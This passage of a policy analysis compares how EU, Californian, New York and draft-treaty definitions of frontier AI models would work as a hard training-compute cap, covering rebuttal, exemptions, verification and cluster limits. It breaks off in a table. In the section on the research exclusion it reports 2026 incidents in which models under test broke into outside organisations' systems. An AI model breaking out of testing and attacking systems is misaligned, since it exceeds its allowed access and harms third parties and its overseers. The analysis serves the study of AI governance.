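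### Fixed definitions and assumed intentions

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a frontier model, with no presumption to rebut. Its developer can dispute the count but can't avoid that classification by showing that the model is harmless. The definition also excludes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, even if that model is dangerous.

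This is the closest domestic wording to a hard cap, and states can use it because the consequences are mild. A developer of a harmless frontier model has to write some arguably unnecessary reports, but giving every such developer a hearing might cost more than the reports.

The draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* contains a presumption about the developer's purpose. Under Article II, AI development that breaks the treaty's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

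The article provides no way to rebut this assumption, so it is probably a conclusive presumption, a rule that applies whatever the evidence shows. A practical reason for this is that intentions are hard to prove, and a government could otherwise defend an illegal run by saying that its developer only wanted a better medical assistant.

However, the treaty's assumption that a developer exceeding its limit is trying to build superintelligence is usually factually wrong. Developers had already trained dozens of models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and none of them was a superintelligence. The EU presumption at least rests on a real correlation between compute and capability. Under the treaty, a developer that exceeded the limit because it left some synthetic data out of its count would officially be trying to build superintelligence, and its government would be accused of allowing this, which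 could make an accounting dispute much more serious.

The numerical limit already makes a training run above it illegal, so the treaty doesn't need a presumption to do that. It would be safer to prohibit the run regardless of its purpose and consider intent only when setting the penalty, when a developer could show that it had made an honest mistake.

### Has anyone used the EU procedure?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a provider successfully rebutting the presumption or of the European Commission designating a model. The Commission's July announcement of its new enforcement powers, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), mentions neither.

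Outsiders could find it hard to tell when a rebuttal has succeeded. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. But a model that was no longer classified as systemic-risk would just be absent from the list, and readers might not know that it had ever passed the threshold.

The procedure is also new. Providers could contest the presumption from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce the rules until a year later. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties, so the office was already treating some models as systemic-risk models. The requests went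 to more than 30 companies, according to *More than 30 AI companies were covered*, and the Commission hadn't named them.

Designation has had even less time to develop. The scientific panel held its first meeting only shortly before the July announcement. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document in which the Commission gave low priority to rules on the criteria for designating models. The Commission can still use Annex XIII as it stands, but the document suggests that the Commission didn't expect to designate many models soon.

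There is no track record of how strict the Commission would be, how long it would take to decide or how often it would be wrong. Treaty negotiators could borrow the procedure's wording, but they would have no evidence from practice that it works.

### The argument against rebuttal

The case against giving developers a right of rebuttal under a cap has five steps:

1. Compute is an imperfect measure of capability, so a threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.
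2. A presumption allows someone to correct these errors case by case.
3. Correcting them requires a decider that the parties trust, and enough time to examine the evidence.
4. The states in a treaty may have neither.
5. A right of rebuttal would then become a route to exemptions.

Few people dispute that training compute is an imperfect measure. The Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and it overstates the generality of the transcription model while understating the capabilities of DeepSeek-V3.

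Case-by-case correction works less well before training than after it. In the EU, a provider can finish its model, test it and submit the results. Under a cap, a developer would need permission before training, so much of its evidence would be forecasts. Mistakes can also be more serious under a cap. If the Commission wrongly rejects a rebuttal, the provider does some unnecessary paperwork, and if it wrongly accepts one, it can reverse the decision. If a treaty body wrongly allows a dangerous model, the model will still exist after the body withdraws permission, and someone may already have copied the weights.

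By international standards, the EU is unusually well equipped to decide whether a presumption has been rebutted. The Commission alone enforces these rules, and the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation of them. Even so, the Commission relies heavily on the companies it supervises. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that providers' own criteria and internal knowledge still partly define safety and compliance.

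Reviewing rebuttals may also be too much work for the AI Office. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that the office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi 2026) said in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the coming months. If many of their providers contested the presumption, the safety unit would have to examine each case alongside its other work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for enforcement.

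A treaty would start from a worse position. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that 22 countries have signed an initiative led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. The EU backs it, but the United States opposes international regulation, and President Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". Even if states created the body, the power to monitor is much smaller than the power to decide which country's developer may exceed a limit.

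A fair review also takes longer than training. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 10,000 H100s reaches the cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 28 hours. During a two-week review, it could perform another 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, twelve times the cap.

The last step, that weak deciders would make exemptions easy to get, is plausible but less certain. Developers with the most to gain would apply most often, and they would know far more about their models than the examiners would. If 30 developers a year each submitted a misleading case, and the examiners had an independent 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that at least one would get through in a given year would be about 79%.

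But a treaty body could also be too strict. If the United States and China each had a veto, they might reject almost every rebuttal out of mutual suspicion, and the right to rebut would have little practical effect. The greater danger is probably that each government would approve the other's project in return for approval of its own. Both would then have a model above the cap despite having followed the procedure.

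### What a cap without exceptions would cost

The main objection to an absolute cap is that it would forbid harmless training, so states might refuse to join it or later abandon it. At MIRI's price per operation, the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP transcription model would cost only about $1.5 million to train. A government that had to ban it might reasonably question whether the ban protected anyone.

If the government left the treaty as a result, all its developers could train at any scale. A few carefully checked exemptions might therefore prevent more dangerous training than they allowed. Flexibility also has support outside industry. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about AI, supported a rebuttal mechanism for the EU threshold. But they were discussing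 duties to manage risk, so their support may not extend to a ban.

The strength of this reply depends on how many harmless projects need more than 10^24 FLOP. If only a few do, an absolute cap does little harm and gives states little reason to leave, but a treaty body could also examine each application thoroughly. If many do, an absolute cap does a lot of harm, but the treaty body would also have more applications to examine and be more likely to make a bad decision.

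A hard cap is also easier to explain. A government can tell its public that nobody may train beyond a certain point, including its own companies and military. An exception for a trusted company or an international laboratory is harder to justify, because a dangerous model could escape control no matter who built it.

That objection is strong against exemptions for particular developers but weak against exemptions for particular kinds of model. A transcription model is probably harmless because of what it learns to do, whichever country it is trained in. A treaty could therefore exempt narrow models but not general ones, however responsible the developer seemed.

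### Three designs for a treaty

Negotiators could adopt an absolute cap, a cap that developers may exceed with prior authorisation, or a cap that developers can rebut after giving notice. For the third option, the table is based on the assumption that developers may continue training after giving notice, as EU providers may.

| | Absolute cap | Prior authorisation | Rebuttal after notice |
|---|---|---|---|
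| May a run pass 10^24 FLOP before a decision? | No | No | Yes |
| What happens if the deciders disagree? | No decision is needed | The run can't pass the cap | The run continues |
| What must the treaty body examine? | The operation count | The count and the planned model | The count and a model already in training |
| Most likely serious failure | States refuse to join, or leave | Governments trade approvals | A dangerous model is finished before the review |

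Rebuttal after notice would be the worst design for a prohibition. The developer would formally still have to prove its case, but it could keep training unless the other states agreed to stop it. A run of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP on the 10,000-chip cluster would end only 14 hours after passing the cap, so the review might well begin after the model was finished.

Negotiators could fix this by requiring the developer to stop at 10^24 FLOP until it received an answer. But rebuttal would then be prior authorisation, except that the developer would apply later. The EU can let providers continue during the review because they have to meet the extra safety duties in the meantime, whereas the only comparable duty under a cap is to stop training.

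Prior authorisation is the better choice if states can agree on a short list of exempt purposes. Disagreement among the deciders wouldn't weaken the limit, because if they never agreed on any application, the design would work exactly like an absolute cap. The absolute cap is still safer if negotiators expect the main governments to trade approvals.

Authorisation would need tighter rules than a list of purposes. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for purposes such as "medical technology", which could describe both a model that reads X-rays and a general model that can answer medical questions. The treaty should define exemptions by what the model can do and what data it trains on, which inspectors could check before the run. It could also set a second limit, perhaps 10^25 FLOP, that no exempt run may exceed. An unanswered application should count as refused, unlike in the If Anyone Builds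 It draft.

Several EU rules would be useful here. The applicant should bear the burden of proof, and promises of good security shouldn't count as evidence that a model is harmless. An authorisation should lapse if the developer's information turns out to be substantially incomplete or misleading. The procedure for evaluations and fines, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, also covers selecting independent experts and protecting confidential information. A treaty body would need rules on both to examine a company's unreleased model.

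The exemption must also cover any later training of the model. Under MIRI's post-training limit, a developer could train the 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP transcription model with up to another 10^23 FLOP, about 7% of the original compute. If the developer used that allowance to train it on general text, the model might no longer be narrow. Any further training of an exempt model should therefore need a new authorisation.

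## Which models and developers would domestic definitions leave outside a cap?

Each domestic law covers a model only if it meets conditions besides passing a compute threshold. In the EU, the model must be general-purpose and placed on the market. In California and New York, it must be a foundation model, and the heaviest duties apply only if its developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue. If any of these conditions is unmet, the developer may have few or no duties, however much compute it has used.

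Some conditions limit what a law covers, while others limit only which developers must file something. Under a disclosure law, both kinds reduce paperwork for some developers. Under a cap, training outside the law's coverage would be legal, but a filing condition should not affect whether a run is allowed. A drafter who copied a filing condition into the definition of a prohibited run would accidentally exempt some runs from the cap.

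| Condition | Where it appears | What it limits | Who could exceed a cap that copied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placed on the market | EU | Coverage | A developer that never releases its model |
| Not in research or testing before release | EU | Coverage | Almost anyone |
| General-purpose or foundation model | EU, California, New York, FRONTIER Act bill | Coverage | A developer that describes its model as narrow |
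| Defence and national security | EU | Coverage | Armed forces and their contractors |
| Lawful federal activity | California, FRONTIER Act bill | Which risks count | A government and its contractors |
| Revenue or spending | California, New York, FRONTIER Act bill | Filing | A rich laboratory with few sales |
| Open-source licence | EU, except for systemic-risk models | Filing | Anyone who publishes the weights |

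### Models that nobody has released

The EU AI Act is largely a product law. It applies to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the Union, which means supplying a model there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", whether for payment or free of charge. The European Commission's examples include offering a model through a chatbot, a cloud service or a public download page. This trigger is reasonable for a law that protects people from unsafe products, since products rarely harm customers before they leave the laboratory.

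A treaty that copied the EU AI Act's wording would leave out models that a company kept for its own staff, because they would not have been placed on a market. It would also leave out a defence ministry's models, because the ministry would not be engaged in commercial activity. Developers can also avoid the Act by clearly excluding distribution and use of their models in the EU. A firm that then builds such a model into a product and sells it there becomes the provider instead. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, advises American developers who want to stay outside the Act to write that exclusion into their contracts.

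The Commission treats an internally used model as placed on the market if the developer's staff rely on it for work that is "essential for providing a product or service" to outsiders, or if its use affects people's rights in the EU. Weil concludes that other purely internal models are generally outside the Act. The "essential" test is hard to apply to a model that writes code for its developer's next product. The developer could say that its engineers would have managed without the model, and a regulator might struggle to disprove that.

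Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, examines another way the Act might reach internal models. The Act also covers "putting into service" an AI system, which includes supplying it for the provider's "own use in the Union". This rule applies to systems and not to models by themselves, but under Recital 97 a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, also read the Act this way, although they note that its key boundaries remain untested, and Pistillo calls the whole matter an open question. This route would probably not cover a laboratory that used its model only in California.

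Even the broadest reading would apply too late for a cap, because it would cover a model only once someone put it to use. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. A cap that applied only at release would have left the finished model in use for those six months before anyone could object to its training.

### The research exclusion and the 2026 dispute

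The EU Act leaves out research in three places:

- Article 3(63) removes from the definition of a general-purpose model those "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.
- Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that someone develops and uses solely for scientific research.
- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before release, other than testing in real-world conditions.

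Legislators included Article 2(8) to protect scientific freedom and let companies experiment before they had a product. In a cap, it would exempt almost everything the treaty was supposed to forbid, because training is a development activity and normally happens before release.

Several incidents in 2026 have made the exclusion controversial within EU law too. In July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

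The Commission has described its powers in two ways. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that providers' duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A month later, an unnamed Commission official took a narrower position, telling Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." In the official's view, the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays the Euronews report, also quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry as saying that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing. He called it a stretch to treat an escaped agent as one its developer had put into service.

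The Commission has so far asked questions but made no findings. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January.

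Scannell's reading fits the text better for the tests themselves. The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly help the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody intended these models to escape. The Commission has a stronger case about the harm that followed. It could also argue that a model under test was a later stage of one already on the market, since its guidelines treat both as the same model. The Act's text establishes the exclusion, but how it applies to an escape is unsettled.

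A win for the Commission would still be of little use to a treaty drafter. Its argument covers only models that leave their developer's data centre and affect the market, but a cap must also forbid models that stay securely inside.

### Anyone who starts a training run

California uses an earlier trigger. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law regulates entities that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. The FRONTIER Act bill uses almost the same words. These definitions cover a developer even if it never sells or releases anything, or abandons the run halfway. "Initiated" probably also covers a company that orders a run on somebody else's chips. This is the best domestic wording for a cap, which could forbid anyone to train, or begin training, a model above the limit.

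In the existing laws, though, the early trigger has little immediate effect. California's transparency report is due only when a developer deploys a model. If a developer below the revenue limit trained a frontier model and kept it private, it would mainly have to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. The vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began, including adopting safety protocols and being able to shut the model down, but legislators left those duties out of SB 53.

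American bills differ on this point. Kwon and Casper also examined the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, and found that its enforcement provisions apply only when a developer releases a system externally.

The FRONTIER Act bill limits its definitions to commerce, a condition that a treaty should drop. It covers only foundation models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce" and only developers operating in such commerce. Congress often uses this phrase because the US Constitution gives it power over commerce between states and with foreign countries. American courts read the phrase broadly, and "used" can cover a company's internal work. But another country's officials would have no reason to follow American case law, and could say that a model built by a public laboratory had nothing to do with commerce.

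A treaty needs its own rule for which training runs each state is responsible for. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty applied to tests "at any place under its jurisdiction or control". A compute treaty could use the same phrase and add runs that a state's own companies conduct or order abroad. Without that addition, a company could avoid the cap by renting chips in a country that hadn't joined.

### Revenue and spending

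In California, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report at deployment and report serious incidents. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, which also has to cover risks from internal use. New York uses the same revenue threshold. The threshold spares small companies the cost of compliance but does not change which models count as frontier models.

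A developer must meet both a revenue condition and a spending condition to enter either of the two higher tiers in the FRONTIER Act bill. The figures cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, summaries of internal risk |
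| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed independent organisation |

A laboratory that raised $6 billion from investors, spent $5 billion of it on AI and earned $40 million would not count as "large". It might have one of the most capable models in the world but no duty to register or to send the government summaries of its internal risks. Congress could fix this by changing "both" to "either" in the definition, so that meeting one test would be enough.

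A cap's prohibition should not include any version of these limits. MIRI estimates that 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars, so a developer could pay for almost a thousand training runs at the cap before reaching the bill's $1 billion figure. A revenue limit could also leave out a state laboratory, which might have no revenue. The limits cause less trouble in the domestic definitions partly because those use a compute threshold a hundred times higher.

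A treaty could still consider a developer's finances when administering the cap. Under the MIRI draft agreement, a run of 10^22 FLOP needs approval even though the compute costs only about $10,000. A treaty could waive the inspection fee for a small firm or give it a simpler form, as long as the firm still needed approval. The rule on affiliates is worth copying for this purpose because it prevents a large company from claiming the waiver through a subsidiary.

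The EU exempts developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence from some documentation requirements, unless the model presents systemic risk. This rewards openness, but publishing the weights of a model that exceeded a training cap would make the violation harder to reverse.

### Universities

Academic exemptions rest on the sensible assumption that researchers do less harm than large companies and can't afford much compliance work. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul first signed excluded accredited universities from its "large developer" category to the extent that they did academic research. The European Commission set its indicative threshold for general-purpose models at 10^23 FLOP after removing from its examples several smaller models that academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research.

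University training runs can now exceed a treaty cap of 10^24 FLOP. In 2025, ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. An academic exemption would therefore allow a general language model trained with more than six times the compute limit. It would also give companies a reason to move their largest runs into university partnerships.

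### Government and military programmes

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, mainly because EU member states have kept national security under their own control. The Council of Europe's AI convention also excludes national defence.

The American exclusion is less direct. Like California's law, the proposed FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company that trains a frontier model for the Pentagon is still a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to assess risks from the government's lawful use. In a treaty, "lawful" would be circular, because a government could pass a law authorising its own project.

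A cap has to cover state programmes. A model's abilities don't depend on who owns the data centre, so a military model above the limit would be as dangerous as a commercial one, perhaps more so. Governments could also get around a cap that covered only companies by hiring those companies or taking over their forbidden projects. The same run, with the same engineers and chips, would then be legal. Neither the United States nor China would have much reason to restrain its companies while the other's army kept training models above the limit.

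A treaty cap has to bind the state's own conduct, which a domestic statute seldom needs to do. Arms control treaties have wording for this. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, each side undertook "to prohibit, to prevent, and not to carry out" tests above the limit. The first two verbs cover other people's conduct, and the third covers the state's own. Miotti's draft also explicitly covers both civilian and military systems.

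Governments may reply that they can't let foreign inspectors examine military code and data. This is a serious obstacle, particularly under the MIRI draft, which requires inspectors from both the United States and China to approve large runs. But it is a reason to check military runs more secretly, not to exempt them. The FRONTIER Act bill similarly lets a developer that deploys a model confidentially for national security reasons delay publishing its report, as long as the government receives it. A treaty could keep the details of a military run from the public and most member states, while requiring the technical body to verify the chips and the operation count. States could still use models below the cap for defence. If they refused even this limited verification, the agreement would in practice restrain only companies.

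### General and narrow models

The generality condition is the strongest candidate for inclusion in a treaty, because a weather model and a general assistant trained with the same compute don't pose the same danger. But the laws define generality differently. Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The American definition requires a foundation model to be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many distinctive tasks. The EU definition therefore depends on what the model can do, and the American one also depends on what its developer intended.

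It can be unclear whether a domestic definition covers a model such as Evo 2, a biology model that the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the six-operations rule. It produces no language, images or video, so the Commission's indicative criterion suggests it isn't general-purpose. Under the American definition, one government could call it narrow because it works only with DNA, while another could call it general because its data came from all branches of life and it can both assess mutations and design new sequences.

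A narrow model could still be dangerous. Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than its general threshold, and Evo 2's training compute was more than 20 times that lower threshold. An exemption for "scientific models" would therefore cover a category that American officials had singled out for extra attention.

The Commission gives a 10^24 FLOP model for playing chess or video games as an example of a model outside its rules, because it can't generate language or images and performs only a narrow set of tasks. This reasoning is convincing for chess, but a model trained on thousands of different games might learn to explore unfamiliar places, plan ahead and deceive opponents without being able to generate language. Its developer could add language later, perhaps with relatively little compute.

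There is an even stronger case for exempting weather forecasting models than for exempting a harmless transcription model, because without better forecasts people could lose warnings of storms and floods. But exemptions for narrow models could lead every developer to describe its project as narrow.

The nuclear treaties dealt with a similar claim about purpose. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty did not cover explosions for peaceful uses, such as digging canals. In 1976, the two governments signed a companion treaty that applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each individual peaceful explosion, because a peaceful explosion could provide much the same knowledge as a weapon test. Training runs, by contrast, differ in ways that inspectors can check. A weather model needs different data from a general assistant and produces different outputs, so an exemption can depend on those facts instead of the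 developer's stated purpose.

Combined with prior authorisation and an upper limit, such as 10^25 FLOP, the wording could be:

*A Party may authorise a training run above the limit only if the model:*

- *performs a single task listed in the annex;*
- *trains only on the kinds of data that the annex lists for that task;*
- *starts from new weights, or from those of a model authorised for the same task;*
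- *produces no computer code or biological sequences, and produces language only as a transcript of its input.*

*These conditions apply equally to companies, universities and public authorities.*

Models for weather, chess and transcription could qualify. Apertus would fail the single-task condition, and so would an agent trained on thousands of games. Evo 2 would fail because it generates DNA. Similar models could help to develop medicines, so negotiators might want a separate procedure for them that includes a review by biosecurity experts. The annex would also need to define tasks narrowly, as in "forecasting the weather", which is specific enough to inspect, because a phrase like "supporting scientific research" could describe almost any general model.

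## Why can a disclosure definition fail when it is used to prohibit training?

A definition can cover the right models and count their compute correctly but still work badly in a prohibition. Under a reporting law, developers gain little by disputing the definition, and officials have time to clarify it. A developer that misses a report can usually file it late, and the regulator can start from the developer's own figures. A training cap has none of these advantages. Developers would have far more to gain by exploiting any gap in the wording, and they would need to know what the wording meant before training started. The governments enforcing the cap might not trust each other's figures.

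### What an exclusion is worth

A developer has more to gain from avoiding a training cap than from avoiding a disclosure requirement, because the cap prohibits the run while the requirement only adds paperwork. In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer has an argument that part of its computation doesn't count, with a 10% chance of success. The argument is worth about $200,000 if it can only save a report that costs $2 million to prepare, but $50 million if it would allow a model that will earn $500 million. A developer might therefore ignore an exclusion in a reporting law but redesign its training methods around the same exclusion in a cap.

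The cost of computing is only a small part of what a company could lose under a training cap. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, a large company could easily write off a run it had to stop at the cap. But a company planning a 10^26 FLOP model would lose the product and all the sales it expected from it.

A cap also changes the incentives of the developer's government. When a developer disputes an exclusion in a domestic law, the regulator has reason to argue for the stricter reading. Under a treaty, the developer's government may prefer the looser reading, because its economy and armed forces could benefit from the model. The only party with a strong reason to object may be a rival state that knows much less about the training run.

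Developers already put some effort into avoiding disclosure laws, as Weil's advice on keeping models out of the EU shows. A training cap would give them more reason than they have ever had to test the exclusions for published synthetic data, failed experiments or narrow models. So if those exclusions cause little trouble in a reporting law, that is weak evidence that they would work under a cap.

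### Who decides what the words mean?

California and New York count computing that a developer uses for "other material modifications" to an earlier model. Neither law specifies what makes a modification material. This is tolerable in a reporting law, because officials can publish guidance after seeing real cases, and a developer that is unsure can file a report to be safe. If the guidance changes, developers follow the new version from then on.

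Under a prohibition, a developer needs to know whether a training run is legal before starting it. If officials decide afterwards that a modification was material, a run that the developer believed was legal becomes a violation. Partly for this reason, American courts can strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to follow. Under a vague cap, a developer can be sure of complying only by giving up the run.

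States share some rules for reading treaties, which are set out in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). China joined the convention in 1997. The United States never ratified it, but the US government accepts much of it as customary law. Under Article 31, states must read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They must also consider later agreements about the meaning and later practice that shows the parties agree on it. If the meaning is still ambiguous, states can consult the drafting records under Article 32.

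These rules would not settle the synthetic data example, in which the total is either 7.7 × 10^23 or 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a treaty with California's wording, the developer's government could argue in good faith that generating a dataset doesn't modify a model in the ordinary meaning of the words. A rival government, also in good faith, could cite the treaty's purpose, which is to limit the computing that goes into capable models. The drafting records might not help, since negotiators often choose a vague phrase when they can't agree on a precise one.

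Translation could add to the problem, because under Article 33 each official language version normally has equal authority. A Chinese text might translate "material" as *shízhìxìng* (substantive) or *zhòngdà* (major), and a light round of fine-tuning could be substantive without being major.

The meaning of a general term can also change over time. In 2009, the International Court of Justice ruled that "commerce" in an 1858 treaty between Costa Rica and Nicaragua had come to include carrying tourists. If several states allowed training runs that might breach the cap and nobody protested, the case for interpreting the definition to permit them would gradually become stronger. To protect its position, a state would have to object each time it learned of such a run.

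The Vienna Convention doesn't provide a judge for ordinary disputes about what a treaty means, and neither the United States nor China accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Under the MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the Coalition Technical Body could offer an interpretation, but either country could veto it, so if the two disagreed about a definition, neither's reading would prevail.

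Under the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the legality of testing some missile defences in space depended on a phrase of this kind. The United States and the Soviet Union attached a statement to the treaty about missile defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. The US government at first read the treaty as forbidding tests of such systems in space. In 1985, when it was planning space-based defences, the Reagan administration announced a broader reading that allowed these tests. The Soviet Union and several leading US senators rejected this reading, and the Clinton administration returned to the stricter one in 1993.

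An important advantage of open wording is that it can cover methods nobody has invented yet. Scher and colleagues define AI broadly because a ban on machine learning alone might encourage researchers to look for another route to superintelligence. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons and also lists specific chemicals for inspectors to monitor. A compute treaty could likewise combine a general rule with a detailed list. It would also need a way for unsure developers to get a ruling, and they would have to wait for it before training.

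### A trained model can't be untrained

A developer that misses a filing deadline can usually file late and pay a penalty. Some delays cause lasting harm, especially if a serious incident goes unreported, but the regulator still gets the information it wanted. An illegal training run has no comparable remedy, because the finished model already exists.

Earlier treaties could reverse some violations because they dealt with large physical objects. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the naval powers had to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the 1991 START treaty, which made the United States and the Soviet Union phase out more than four thousand warheads each. Other states can watch a ship being broken up, but nobody can prove that every copy of a model's weights is gone. The weights of a 40-billion-parameter model take up about 80 gigabytes at 16 bits per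 parameter, which fits on a memory stick.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security also warned in the AI Diffusion Rule that stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously", and that after even one leak it would be difficult to stop them spreading further.

A dangerous model would also make the treaty harder to run. Scher and colleagues argue that governments would then have to control how people used models as well as how developers trained them, which would require more invasive measures. Their draft focuses on training partly to avoid such measures.

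Deletion can still work if inspectors monitored the run from the beginning and know where the developer stored each copy. Deletion would matter most to the treaty after a secret run, but it is much less convincing in that case.

Several domestic counting rules depend on facts that a developer learns only after the computation is finished, which affects whether a treaty can use them. In the EU, compute from a failed data-generation experiment doesn't count, but the developer can't know in advance that the experiment will fail. The EU test for a modifier is whether the model's capabilities changed significantly, which also becomes clear only later. A developer preparing a report can wait for these facts, but under a cap it would have to count all doubtful work from the start and subtract any that turned out not to count.

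### What can another government check?

Domestic laws start from the developer's own estimate. A regulator that doubts the estimate can demand records, question employees and seek penalties for false statements. A foreign government has none of these powers unless the treaty provides them, and it has little reason to accept an estimate from a rival's leading AI company.

From outside a data centre, an intelligence service can try to estimate how many chips it contains, how long they have been running and how much power they use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes, before counting cooling and other equipment. Sixteen H100s need about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car.

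The number of chips and the running time give an upper limit on the compute. Running continuously at peak 8-bit speed, 100 H100s can perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in 30 days, so a site of that size couldn't complete an illegal run in one month. A site with 1,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the cap, but that capacity doesn't prove the site broke the cap, because it may have used the chips to answer customers' questions that month.

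Outsiders can't see a model's parameter count or how many tokens it was trained on, so they can't use the architecture-based method to check the developer's estimate. They also can't see what the computation was for. Generating synthetic data and serving customers both involve running a finished model, so they look much the same on a power meter, although the first may count toward a new model's total and the second doesn't. The same is true of an abandoned experiment and a successful one.

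A treaty should therefore avoid rules that depend on the developer's purpose wherever a physical fact would suffice. For example, it could count all model output that enters a training dataset, because an inspector with access to the dataset and generation logs could check this.

The MIRI draft tries to reveal the hidden facts through inspections. Besides reviewing the code and data before a large run, the technical body can request saved copies of the model during training. An inspector could then repeat a short part of the run from one copy and check whether the result matches the next copy. To protect company secrets, inspectors may not take storage devices or data out of the facility, and the technical body must log access to sensitive data.

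Recent American proposals for independent checks wouldn't fill this gap. Under the FRONTIER Act bill, auditors would check whether a large developer followed its own safety framework, and licensed organisations would assess whether the largest developers managed catastrophic risks adequately. Neither group's job includes recounting the operations, even though the count determines whether the bill covers a model.

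### The 16-chip limit

Inspectors can only examine a run if they know where the chips are, which is the reason for the MIRI draft's rule on clusters above 16 H100s. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It uses the same limit. Chips form a cluster if any of these conditions is true:

- They are in the same place.
- The total bandwidth between the machines is above 25 gigabits per second.
- They are networked to work on the same task.

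The bandwidth figure is higher than an ordinary internet connection can provide, so the rule shouldn't affect people at home. The third condition covers slower links, but it depends on what the chips are doing, which outsiders may not be able to see.

Both drafts rate an H100 at 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform about 7.9 × 10^15 operations per second and need about 15 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, or four years to reach 10^24. Developers can halve these times to 7.3 days and two years by training in 8-bit arithmetic, so two years is the safer figure to plan around for 10^24 FLOP.

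Newer chips can also use 4-bit numbers. The drafts measure a cluster by multiplying its speed by the numbers' length in bits, so a cluster at the limit could perform four times as many 4-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If developers learned to train large models mainly in 4-bit arithmetic, an unmonitored cluster could reach the cap in about a year. The cluster limit would then have to fall, even if the training cap stayed the same.

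The table shows what could happen if larger clusters escaped monitoring. The times assume 50% utilisation.

| H100s in the cluster | How hard it is to find (Scher and colleagues) | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit | Time to 10^24 FLOP, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 6 hours | 3 hours |
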